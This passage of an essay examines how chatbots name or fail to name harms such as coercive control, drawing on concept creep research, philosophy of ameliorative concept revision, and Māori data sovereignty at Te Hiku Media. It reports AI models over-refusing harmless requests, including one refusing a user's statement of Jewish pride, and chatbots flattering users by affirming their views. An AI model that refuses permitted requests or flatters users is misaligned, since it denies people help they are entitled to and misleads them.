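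A better habit would be to ask before naming. In *Listening to those who've been let down by language* (BroadAgenda, 2023), Nick Willis argues that a hearer who meets an unfamiliar term can ask what the speaker means by it, and so borrow the concept. A chatbot usually knows the term but lacks the facts, which the user has. It could ask Nadia what happens when she comes home late, or whether she could stop showing receipts if she wanted to. Her answers would distinguish a man who worries from one who punishes her, and would give her reasons she could share with someone else. But questions take time, and a woman who has ten minutes alone with her phone may need the name and a telephone number straight away.

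### Whose standard is it?

Chang and colleagues scored the replies against what an advocate on coercive control would do, and they concede that this approach is broadly Western. A critic could therefore say that the high-scoring models imposed a foreign idea of a good relationship on women who had asked only for help with a letter, and that doing so was paternalistic.

They reply to the charge of paternalism by saying that the critic has misread what they measured. One of their three criteria was whether the chatbot's reply affirmed the woman's right to decide, including her right to reject its interpretation. They regard naming the control, answering her self-blame and affirming her agency as a minimum that protects her ability to make any choice, whatever tradition she lives in.

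To the charge that the standard is Western, they reply that a standard adapted to local custom would fail the very women whose surroundings permit the control. A chatbot also can't infer custom from language, because a woman who writes in Arabic may live in Barcelona. They add that a Western bias in the standard can't explain where models gave way, since a French model gave way in French, just as Chinese models did in Chinese.

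The point about language is convincing. The argument from the French model is less convincing, because it concerns why the scores varied, and a standard could be badly chosen even if every model met it equally well. The researchers themselves see a drawback in spreading a standard from the English-speaking world to every language.

Data & Society's *How AI Systems Can Misread Domestic Violence* draws on interviews with Muslim women who had lived with domestic violence. It describes their recovery as something they negotiated over time with family, faith, law and community, and seldom as a single decision to resist. It treats autonomy as depending on whether a woman's constraints leave her a meaningful choice. This is no reason to avoid naming a husband's control, since a woman can know what he is doing and still decide to stay for now, or to ask an aunt or an imam to speak to him before she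 thinks about the police.

It is, however, a reason not to treat outright refusal as the only acceptable reply. Going along with the demand may keep the woman in the script safe for now, as with Nadia's timetable. A chatbot could tell her that this is control, that it isn't her fault and that the decision is hers. If she decides to share her location until she has somewhere else to go, it could then help her write two neutral sentences agreeing to do so. Chang and colleagues' scoring would not have counted that reply as holding the line.

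## Concept creep, when words for harm cover too much

A chatbot that calls every jealous boyfriend abusive fails people, as does one that never uses the word. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual spread of harm-related concepts to milder cases and new kinds of cases. He argued that this had happened to abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma.

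### Downward and outward

A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to different kinds of case. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, illustrate both with bullying. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. It spread horizontally to adults at work, shunning and online messages. It spread vertically as people dropped the old conditions, so bullying can now include acts that are unintended, happen only once or target an equal.

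The concept of trauma has also broadened. According to *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021), psychologists and psychiatrists four decades earlier counted an event as traumatic only if it was life-threatening, outside normal experience, and experienced directly. More recent definitions include fairly common events and events experienced only indirectly. "Abuse" spread horizontally when it came to include neglect, which is a failure to act.

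Haslam thinks concept creep mainly reflects a growing sensitivity to harm and has mixed results. Calling neglect abuse marks it as something that needs a remedy. But broad concepts may also trivialize the worst cases and divide people into victims and villains. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* associates the hopeful view of concept creep with the political left and the worried view with the right. But *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* found that people also differ in how broadly they apply concepts associated with the right, such as terrorism.

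### How researchers measure a word's spread

Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, track three properties of the contexts in which a word appears. Breadth is how varied those contexts are. The researchers turn each sentence that contains the word into a vector, u or v, and average

1 − cos(u, v)

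over all pairs of sentences. The result is near zero if the sentences all mean much the same thing. Intensity is how agitating the neighbouring words are, going by Americans' ratings of nearly 14,000 words, and sentiment is how pleasant they are. Rising breadth suggests horizontal creep and falling intensity suggests vertical creep. The researchers also count intensifiers, because if writers increasingly put "severe" or "serious" in front of a word, the bare word has probably become milder.

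Some, but not all, of the words suspected of concept creep have broadened in meaning. Vylomova and Haslam compared about 826,000 psychology abstracts with about 254,000 general American texts, all from 1970 to 2017. In psychology, "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" have broadened since the 1990s, although "bullying" narrowed again in the 2010s. "Trauma" and "prejudice" stayed about as broad as before. The changes were weaker in general English.

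The results for vertical creep are just as uneven. In *Semantic Shifts in Mental Health-Related Concepts*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2023) scored the severity of words appearing near each term from 2 (pleasant and calm) to 18 (unpleasant and agitating). In general English, the words around "addiction", "grief", "stress" and "worry" became milder between 1970 and 2016, but those around "anger" and "distress" did not. "Trauma" had moved to milder contexts in psychology abstracts, while *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* found that "anxiety" and "depression" had moved to more severe ones.

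Haslam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual, from 1980 to 2013. It found no general trend towards looser diagnostic criteria, although those for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did expand.

All the text measures are indirect. "Bullying" would score as broader if newspapers started covering anti-bullying laws, even if everybody still meant the same thing by the word.

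### When serious cases become rare

One explanation for concept creep is that people widen a category when clear examples of it become scarce. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In one, 48 Harvard students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and judged whether each person was a threat. At first, half the faces came from the more threatening end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6 per cent, and they began to see threats in the kinds of faces they had earlier judged harmless. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not change how they judged the faces.

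In another experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. At the start, a third of the proposals were ones that earlier raters had judged unethical. When that share fell to about 4 per cent for one group, the group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. One of these was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record what they did when it made them itch.

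The effect was hard to prevent. In simpler experiments with blue and purple dots, students widened their category of "blue" even after being warned that blue dots would become rarer. Paying them to stay consistent weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The category shrank when blue dots became more common instead.

The participants were students making quick judgments in a single session, so the experiments show one way creep can happen, but not that it explains how the meaning of "bullying" changed over forty years. A shifting standard isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues say that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. People who disagree about concept creep often disagree about whether moral standards are more like the shopper's case or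 the officer's.

### Do language models inherit creep?

A model trained on recent web text will learn the newer, looser uses of "trauma" along with the clinical one. Because the changes were weaker in general English than in psychology, the model's concept of trauma may broaden less than Haslam's examples suggest. The model can also learn to use context to tell the uses apart.

Preference tuning could add more. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability p that a message is harassment, and that missing real harassment is m times as bad as flagging a harmless message. She does best to flag the message whenever

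p > 1/(1 + m).

If m is 9, she flags anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harassment. Her concept of harassment may be narrow, but her labels don't record whether she was sure or only being careful. A model trained on them may learn to treat doubtful cases as harassment.

The choice of raters also matters, because Haslam and colleagues report that people with broad harm concepts are more likely to be women, politically liberal and empathic. As models improve and their worst answers become rare, raters might also begin to mark down answers they would once have accepted. This is a conjecture based on Levari and colleagues' experiments with faces and proposals, which did not involve people rating chatbots.

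Comparisons between models and people give mixed results. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek could pay to punish an unfair division of 30 units. People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high through 20:10. This resembles vertical creep, since the models treated a trivial unfairness much like a serious one.

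*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a different way in which models miss moral distinctions. People thought it ethical to set traps for rats but unethical to set them for stray cats, while the models condemned both. The paper attributes this to models generalizing from similar wording. If so, the error has little to do with caution. Both studies used models that are now old.

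In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), all four models rated media bias lower than people did, which is evidence against a general tendency for models to see too much harm. The models' ratings also changed with the definition in the prompt, mostly by more than people's ratings did. A model may therefore have no fixed range of things it counts as bias, and a developer could widen or narrow that range by rewording an instruction.

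### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is another possible sign of broad harm concepts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as refusing a request that sounds harmful but is benign. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests more often, it may also refuse more of the harmless requests that resemble them.

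Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, many of them older. The table gives the results for four of them on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Gave an unsafe answer to a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
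| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so frequent refusal is not simply a by-product of safety. Some newer models still refuse often. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of harmless queries that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 per cent.

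But over-refusal is weak evidence that a model has a broad concept. A model that refuses a question about killing a computer program is probably reacting to the word "killing", not applying a concept of killing that covers programs. In *AOR-Bench*, every model refused less often on average when given a written description of the background, which suggests that some refusals came from missing context. In the terms used for Nadia's case, a refusal is a matter of uptake, and a model might refuse a request that it would classify as harmless if asked. Researchers could test this by giving a model a set of requests, asking it separately whether each one is harmful, and counting how often the two responses conflict.

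### Borrowed therapeutic words

A chatbot can also contribute to concept creep by agreeing with a user who has already stretched a concept. Suppose a man disagrees with his flatmate about who washed up on Tuesday, and he writes that she is gaslighting him, meaning that she is deliberately making him doubt his memory. If the chatbot sympathizes and repeats the word, it endorses a serious accusation on very little evidence.

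Chatbots seem prone to agreeing with users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a study in which models were 49 per cent more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view. Advice from such a chatbot made people less willing to apologize and more convinced that they were right.

*A Conditional Companion* (2026) describes people with mental health disorders who use chatbots to structure and reframe their thoughts. It argues that chatbots reproduce therapists' techniques without the accountability that makes them work. A therapist who suggests the word "trauma" can see how the patient reacts and change course. The paper didn't measure vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether chatbots use words like "trauma" and "gaslighting" more loosely than people do.

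### Was "sexual harassment" a case of creep?

"Sexual harassment" is the standard example of people filling a conceptual gap. With the phrase, conduct that officials had called personal came to count as a wrong, and psychologists later extended "harassment" to nonsexual conduct as well. If concept creep only meant that a word for harm had come to cover more, "sexual harassment" would also be a clear example of creep.

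Levari's students widened their categories because clear cases had become rare, while Farley's students at Cornell arrived at theirs by discovering how common the cases were. That is a reason to trust the second kind of widening more, but it doesn't show whether a given use of the word is right.

Two cases can test the criteria people might apply. One is Kate Harps, whose boss never touched her but found fault with her typing and her jeans after she stopped going out with him. The other is Tom, an invented office worker. A colleague of the same rank once left him off a lunch invitation by mistake, and a chatbot tells him this is bullying. Calling Harps's treatment harassment extends the word beyond touching, and calling the missed invitation bullying extends that word beyond deliberate, repeated attacks on someone weaker.

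One criterion is whether a label fits the experience. "Sexual harassment" fits what happened to Harps because it explains why the criticism began when the dating stopped. "Bullying" fits Tom's lunch badly, since the people he tells will probably infer that his colleague meant it and may do it again. It could also work as a distorting concept if Tom settles on it and never considers that she forgot. But the inferences people draw from a word change with usage. If enough people call accidental slights bullying, hearers will stop inferring intent and the label will fit Tom's case, so this criterion can't rule out concept creep that has gone far enough.

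**Loss of useful distinctions.** This problem is harder to avoid. "Sexual harassment" let people separate a boss's retaliation from ordinary complaints about typing, and they could still say "leering" or "pinching" when they needed to be specific. Using "bullying" for Tom's lunch blurs the difference between a campaign and a slip, which matters a great deal to someone facing a campaign. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem in five studies with 1,819 Americans, who learned about marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. Participants saw the broadened concepts as less serious. Sexual harassment was one of the three, so having filled a gap doesn't protect a concept from later creep.

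To judge whether a broader word for harm destroys a useful distinction, we have to ask whom the distinction serves. The term "sexual harassment" blurred the line between discrimination and private quarrels, and a federal judge in 1975 might have objected to it for that reason. But that line was useful mainly to employers, and the women it harmed had little say in where it was drawn. The difference between a sustained campaign of bullying and a single slip is useful to nearly everyone, including people accused of bullying.

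**Effects on those who adopt the label.** Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental illness had more favourable attitudes to seeking help, which is good if they are ill but may mean needless treatment if they are not. People with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that a victim of workplace sexism deserved compensation. Harps needed allies who thought that way. Tom might get some sympathy, or he might lose a friend over a lunch. The effects depend heavily on how other people respond. Some people disbelieved Carmita Wood even after the phrase "sexual harassment" was in print, but their disbelief was not evidence against the concept.

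Distinctions should probably count most, with fit as a check on the individual case. Effects matter more to how a chatbot should raise a word than to whether the word applies. On this view, the same word can fill a gap as it spreads in one direction and creep as it spreads in another. "Bullying" gave employees a name for a manager's sustained cruelty when it spread to adults at work, but it became less useful to them when it no longer required intent and repetition. Vertical spread seems more likely than horizontal spread to erase distinctions, though not always, since "sexual harassment" needed to cover leering as well as assault.

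### Too broad and too narrow at once

People complain that chatbots are oversensitive and that they overlook harm, and both complaints can be true of the same model. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short moral scenarios with people's ratings from a 2015 study. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. A model like that might readily tell Thandeka that her family is being unfair to her brother but be slow to notice what he owed them.

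Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. This over-broad response to hate has the same effect as a taboo, because it stops people from talking about belonging to the group. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests on OR-Bench, yet it gave unsafe answers to 9 per cent of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities. That was the highest rate of unsafe answers for any group in any of the models, so it is weak evidence about stronger systems.

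Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *StereoTales*. They had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories, then extracted 1,580 associations between characters' traits, such as being Jewish and working in finance. The models and 247 people in Britain rated on a five-point scale whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. Overall, the models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than people's. They were 0.12 points higher for associations involving gender, but between 0.13 and 0.31 points lower for those involving several other traits, including age, religion, immigration, education and income.

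These differences are small, and nine-tenths of the raters were white, so the panel is not necessarily right where it disagrees with the models. But the pattern was similar across American, European and Chinese developers once the researchers adjusted for each model's overall harshness. They point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training. Education and income have had less attention. Many of the harmful stereotypes the models wrote were about these two subjects, and the models underrated the harm.

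A developer therefore can't correct the problem by making a model uniformly more or less sensitive. Raising every rating by 0.11 points would match the British panel on average but would widen the gap on gender from 0.12 to 0.23.

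## Revising moral concepts as a remedy

To make a model take stereotypes about education and income more seriously without making it harsher about everything else, a developer has to change particular concepts. Philosophers have argued for about twenty-five years over how people should revise their own concepts. An ameliorative revision deliberately changes a concept, or introduces a new one, to better serve a justified purpose.

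### What we want a concept to do

The philosopher Sally Haslanger pointed out in *Gender and Race* (2000) that people who ask "What is knowledge?" may want different things. Some want an account of the concept we already have. Others want to know what kind of thing, if any, our talk of knowledge refers to. Haslanger asked instead why we need a concept at all, "what work we want these concepts to do for us", and which concepts would do it best.

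Haslanger thinks reformers are justified in giving an ordinary word a new definition only if the word keeps its central functions, for example by still helping to explain the core cases people used it for. She also sets a political condition, which she finds harder to state. It depends on whether the reformers' goals are acceptable and on the change's other effects, including unintended ones.

People can revise a concept by coining a word, as the Cornell group did with "sexual harassment". They can also change the definition of an existing word. Falbo gives the example of marriage in North America, where the gay rights movement got people and institutions to apply the word to same-sex couples, who then gained health insurance and residency rights.

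Reformers can also leave a word and its definition alone and change which concept people use in practice. Many people infer that a woman was not raped if she did not physically resist. *Tackling Hermeneutical Injustices in Gender-Affirming Healthcare* (Clanchy 2024) describes Katharine Jenkins's proposal to teach jurors at the start of a trial that this inference is a mistake. The jurors already have the word "rape" and could probably define it. Current language models also usually have the relevant words and definitions, so this kind of revision matters most for them.

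Reformers also need to know how people use a word now. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) argues that a reform project is unlikely to reflect real usage if it considers only a word's standard meaning and ignores what speakers mean by it. The paper recommends measuring the range of a word's uses before trying to change them.

### A revision that leaves people out

Haslanger wanted a concept of "woman" that would help fight injustice. Roughly, she defined someone as a woman if others regularly see or imagine her as having bodily features that suggest a female role in reproduction, her society treats those features as a reason to put her in a subordinate position, and this contributes to her actual subordination. The definition leaves open what the subordination consists of, so it doesn't favour the experience of one class, race or culture. Haslanger accepted that it excludes females whom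 nobody subordinates, writing that for feminist purposes "they are not the ones who matter".

Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, uses four scenarios to show that the definition also excludes many trans women:

- A trans woman does not present as a woman in public, and people take her for a man.
- She presents as a woman, but people see her as a man pretending to be one.
- People accept her as a woman because they believe she has the relevant bodily features.
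- People accept her as a woman because that is how she presents herself, whatever they believe about her body. Jenkins notes that this is common in trans communities.

A trans woman can meet Haslanger's definition only if, most of the time, people accept her as a woman because of bodily features they suppose she has. Haslanger's defence of excluding women who are not oppressed does not justify excluding trans women, who are often severely oppressed.

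Jenkins assumes that trans women are women, and readers who reject that premise will not see every one of these results as a fault. The last scenario is still awkward for Haslanger. Jenkins supposes that the woman in it is subordinated because people see her as a woman, which is the kind of injustice the definition was meant to capture.

Jenkins concludes that feminists need two concepts of "woman", one for a social class that others impose and one for an identity that people live. Kirk-Giannini combines the two in a single rule, under which people's gender depends on their gender identity if they have one and otherwise on their social position.

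A revision of "coercive control" could go wrong in a similar way. To keep attention on inequality between the sexes, campaigners might define it as something men do to women. That definition would exclude Clare, whose wife monitors her messages and controls whom she sees.

Language models can help reformers look for such cases before publishing a definition. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), a model reads a definition, such as "to lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true", and invents a realistic case that the definition gets wrong. The case could be an actor on stage, who says things he doesn't believe but isn't lying. A model then repairs the definition, under instructions not to switch to another concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions, and the process repeats. A charity that tried this with a draft definition of coercive control might learn that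 the definition covers a woman who looks after her husband's bank card because he has dementia.

But the game tests how well a definition fits a concept that people already have. A deliberate revision is meant to conflict with some ordinary judgements. Somebody therefore has to decide which counterexamples reveal faults in the new definition, and a model that learned the old usage is poorly suited to do so.

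### Does a better concept end the injustice?

The case for treating revision as a cure for hermeneutical injustice has four premises:

1. People suffer hermeneutical injustice because the concepts available to them fit their experiences badly.
2. Deliberate revision can supply concepts that fit.
3. Once a fitting concept is available, the person and her hearers will apply it.
4. Once they apply it, she can make her experience understood.

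If all four are true, revision ends the injustice. The term "sexual harassment" is good evidence that deliberate revision can supply a missing concept, and Carmita Wood's case, as Fricker tells it, is the kind that best suits the argument. But as Clanchy (2026) notes in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, the phrase arrived too late to get Wood her benefits.

The premise that people will apply an available concept is much weaker, because sometimes even the victim won't apply it. Goetze imagines that Wendy Sanford's friend never took her to the women's meeting and that Sanford drifted further from feminists. In that case, Sanford might later hear of postnatal depression and still be unable to make sense of it.

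Hearers may also refuse to listen or learn, and Clanchy points out that activists then can't spread a concept to them and education can't correct their inferences. In 2024 Clanchy blamed marginalization when doctors failed to understand why a non-binary patient needed treatment, but by 2026 thought that such a doctor was more likely to be wilfully ignorant. If that is right, another word for the patient's identity would achieve very little.

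When a distorting concept displaces another, as "golden boy" displaced "rapist" in Chanel Miller's case, defining the displaced concept better doesn't help. Reformers would have to weaken the distorting one. Falbo doubts that anyone can do this one concept at a time and puts more hope in social movements that challenge many assumptions together. Taboos are also hard to overcome by revising concepts, since a new word for period pain would soon be as unmentionable as the old one.

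Revision therefore works best when the concept is missing everywhere, which is the problem that current language models are least likely to have.

### Better listeners, a fairer say, or no need to explain

Fricker's best-known remedy is a virtue for listeners, hermeneutical justice. A listener with this virtue is alert to the possibility that a speaker is struggling because of a gap in shared concepts, not because she is foolish or talking nonsense. Suppose Wood had described what the professor did and added that it was a serious wrong. The official might not have seen how the conclusion followed, but if he had the virtue, he would still have given it more credence, because the step might be missing only for lack of available vocabulary. Goetze adds that a good listener can send the speaker to a group that already has the concept she needs.

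This depends on the speaker saying something. Clanchy observes that in the usual account Wood said only that her reasons were "personal", which left even a virtuous official with nothing to interpret. Goetze quotes a broader objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who compares relying on individual virtue in an unjust society to relying on private charity to address mass poverty.

Fricker also wants to end hermeneutical marginalization, so that groups can make and spread their own concepts. Clanchy lists ways to start, including all-women shortlists for elections and proper enforcement of harassment law. Clanchy also describes a temporary measure suggested by Kamili Posey, in which people with a large audience share it with people who lack one. The mostly white survivors of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, have done this for activists of colour such as the Peace Warriors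 in Chicago, whose members have more trouble getting white audiences to see them as victims. Unlike a single new concept, giving marginalized groups a fairer say would also help with problems that no reformer has thought of yet. But it is slow and still relies on other people to listen.

Clanchy instead proposes removing the need to be understood, as a basic income would have done for Wood. Wood had to explain herself only because the official controlled money she needed. Clanchy calls this arrangement hermeneutical gatekeeping and compares it to charging a price. Poverty matters more when people have to pay for food and housing, and a lack of fitting concepts likewise matters more when people have to explain themselves to get what they need.

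Unlike the others, this proposal works equally well whether the official is puzzled or stubborn. It also does not require governments to act first. Clanchy suggests that people can sometimes bypass a gatekeeper, for example by getting money from a local mutual aid group when the benefits office turns them down.

Clanchy's main example is treatment for adult trans patients in Britain's National Health Service. In most of the UK, two doctors at a gender clinic have to be satisfied that a patient needs treatment. A trans man called Joshua told one doctor he'd had penetrative sex with his male partner, and the doctor reacted as if that meant Joshua couldn't be trans. Clanchy would replace this system with informed consent, under which a well-informed adult capable of consenting would have to do little more than ask.

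One worry is that some patients would regret treatment that a doctor might have prevented. Clanchy replies that in several studies 0 to 2 per cent of patients regretted surgery, and that delays are associated with more suicidal thoughts. However, many of those patients had presumably passed assessments like the ones Clanchy wants to abolish, so the figures don't show how many people would regret treatment without an assessment.

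Some explanations are also unavoidable. A court can't compensate a woman for harassment without finding out what happened to her. Clanchy accepts that the remedy would not have helped Sanford, who needed to understand for her own sake that she was not to blame. With her own money and a refuge where no one asked questions, Nadia could leave without convincing anyone that her husband was controlling her, but she would probably still want to know what had happened to her marriage.

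### What a developer can change

Developers can apply similar remedies to a model in most of these cases. The table matches five methods to the tests described earlier: explaining a concept, recognizing it in a case that doesn't name it, choosing it unprompted, and acting on it (uptake).

| Method | What the developer does | Tests it could most directly improve |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary or instruction | Adds definitions to the text the model reads before each conversation | Explanation, recognition |
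| Retrieval | Has the system search chosen documents and give the model the results | Explanation, choice |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of good replies | Choice, uptake |
| Rater guidance | Changes the guidelines for scoring answers | Choice, uptake |
| Asking first | Trains the model to ask a question before it interprets | Recognition, uptake |

A glossary takes the least effort of these remedies, but it works only if a model can build a concept from a description. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested this with a "reverse dictionary" task, in which models read a description and had to supply the word. They did well on objects and on a wider range of words that included some more abstract ones, and larger models generally did better. In the media bias study, rewording a definition also changed how models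 rated particular cases, which is closer to recognizing instances of a concept than supplying a word is.

A definition, however, contains little besides the features that matter, while in Nadia's message they are mixed with excuses for her husband. The reverse dictionary experiments also suggest a problem with newly coined words. When the researchers paired a description with an arbitrary symbol, the model at first repeated the symbol. As they added examples that paired other descriptions with ordinary words, the model gradually went back to the ordinary word for the first description too. In a long conversation, a model might similarly replace a new term from a glossary with everyday vocabulary.

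With retrieval, the developer can add a new concept by adding a document. Queerbot worked this way, and it succeeded on the test of choice when it suggested the word "misogyny", though this is only one anecdote. Retrieval depends on the user's own words, so if Nadia calls her husband a worrier, the search may return advice about anxiety. To avoid this, the collection would need accounts by women who once described their husbands as she does.

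Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples may change what a model tends to mention, as the lighthouse stories suggest. But using a moral concept requires judgement about when it is relevant, which a habit of mentioning lighthouses does not.

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more targeted change. It represents a concept as a pair, C = (c, d), where c is the name and d the definition. An edit keeps the name and replaces the definition, giving C* = (c, d*). The paper then examines how the edit affects the concept's instances, for example whether a model would still count Victoria University Press as a publisher after a developer rewrote the definition of "publisher".

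Users care most about whether a model recognizes instances of a moral concept. Suppose a developer revises a model's definition of coercive control and trains it on replies about husbands who control money and phones. To test whether the revision carries over to new cases, a tester could describe a husband who hides his wife's passport or decides when she may take her medicine, without using the term or repeating details from the training examples. The tester should also include harmless cases, such as a man who locks both passports in a safe after a burglary. If the model recites the new definition but still calls the husband who hides his wife's passport protective, it has improved only at explaining the concept.

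Developers can also alter a model's internal state while it generates text. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have mostly used such methods on broad traits like honesty and harmfulness, which are abstract and hard to specify. Coercive control is similarly abstract, so the methods might work for it. But constantly steering the model towards this concept would also affect conversations about husbands who are worried rather than controlling, which would produce concept creep.

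**Rater guidance.** Changing the guidelines for raters resembles Jenkins's proposal for jurors. Developers could tell raters that abuse need not involve violence and that they should not mark an answer down merely for naming a pattern of control. Raters' preferences can greatly affect how often a model uses a term, but new guidelines may change those preferences only a little. In the media bias study, definitions mostly had less effect on people than on models, so new guidelines might have more influence where a model does the scoring, but a badly worded guideline would also do more damage there.

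Training a model to ask questions is the closest a developer can come to Fricker's virtue of hermeneutical justice. It could help a chatbot recognize control that a user has described in misleading words, and give her safer advice. Measuring this would take a longer conversation than the single message and reply that Chang and colleagues used to test the apology letter. Testers would need a simulated user who knows what happens when she comes home late but mentions it only if the chatbot asks. They should also record how often the questions delay urgent help.

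### If the model changes and society does not

Even if these methods worked perfectly, the women whose experiences the concept describes might have no more say over shared meanings than before, and a critic could say that the developer had treated only a symptom. The philosopher David Ludwig, to whom Clanchy is replying, worries more generally that attention to epistemic justice can crowd out material justice, partly because recognition is the easiest thing for powerful people to concede. Adding "coercive control" to a glossary costs a company almost nothing compared with the cost of providing a bed in a refuge.

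The reply is that a widely used model is part of the society the critic wants to change. A chatbot that many people consult about their marriages helps spread interpretations of social life, as journalism and law do. It took a speak-out, newspaper coverage and years of lawsuits for the term "sexual harassment" to reach women who had never heard of the Cornell group. A chatbot could offer a woman like Nadia a concept the first time she describes her husband to it.

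This is a good answer to the charge that changing a model is irrelevant to marginalization. It doesn't answer the complaint about money, since Nadia may learn the right word and still have nowhere to go. It also makes it more important who chooses the model's concepts. If the developer's staff write the definitions and scoring guidelines alone, they may spread a useful concept while excluding the women it describes from shaping it. For the change to reduce their marginalization, those women would need some power over what the model learns, including the power to reject a definition that the developer likes.

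## Corpora built and controlled by communities

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how language specialists at a Māori radio station held back a new version of the station's speech recognition model. The new version made fewer mistakes overall, but it had begun to mistranscribe local pronunciations of Māori. The specialists could insist on a repair because the station had collected the recordings, trained the model and answered to the tribes whose speech the model transcribed.

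Data sovereignty is a community's authority over how anyone collects, uses and shares data about it or made by it. Indigenous peoples have developed much of the idea. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) treats data as Indigenous if it is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them, or is collected on their territories.

### Authority, openness and privacy

In an invented case, Hana's grandmother explained in Māori to a radio interviewer in 1992 why her nephew was wrong to sell a family cloak. He had looked after it well for years, but he was its guardian, not its owner. She has since died, and a technology company wants the tape of the interview.

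If the company simply adds the tape to its training data, it includes Hana's family but gives them no say. If the station publishes the tape as open data, anyone may use it, but a company with thousands of processors can do far more with it than Hana can. Individual privacy doesn't settle who should decide, because many privacy laws, including the European Union's, don't cover the dead, and one woman's consent to a broadcast may not be enough when the story also belongs to her relatives. Under data sovereignty, the family or the tribe would decide whether the company could use the tape, and they might well agree.

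The CARE principles set out what this authority requires of people who handle Indigenous data. According to ELOKA, an Arctic data service, participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted them in November 2018. University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* describes them as a complement to the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE has four parts:

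- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples must gain from the data.
- Authority to control: others must respect Indigenous peoples' control over it.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data must share how it supports Indigenous self-determination and collective benefit.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage of the data's life.

A well-catalogued tape that anyone could download would satisfy FAIR, but it would satisfy CARE only if Hana's people had agreed to this and benefited from it. The CARE principles are not law, and a company can endorse all four without giving anyone a veto.

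### A speech corpus from the Far North

Te Hiku Media, the station that held back its model, opened in Kaitaia in December 1990 and belongs to five iwi (tribes) of New Zealand's Far North. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) recounts how staff recorded native speakers for its programmes and took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met at a marae (a community's meeting grounds) and passed two resolutions that led the station to adopt digital technology. By 2017 it had digitized thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was slow. A computer could do the work only after being trained on many recordings matched with exact text.

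NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how the station collected its recordings. The station explained the project to elders, won their support and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. Within ten days, more than 2,500 people had signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech. Reading from a script saves a great deal of labour because the text exists before the recording.

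The station holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and does not claim to own them. It manages them according to Māori custom, and any benefit goes back to the people they came from. It won't release the data openly but considers requests. According to the licence, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so simply giving the data away would help others to colonize the station digitally.

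Kaituhi, the station's transcription tool, lets people transcribe their own recordings and remain their guardians. But Te Hiku Media's licence terms forbid anyone to use it to build Māori datasets or language-processing models. Without that rule, a company could run a few years of Māori broadcasts through Kaituhi to produce its own labelled corpus.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its word error rate,

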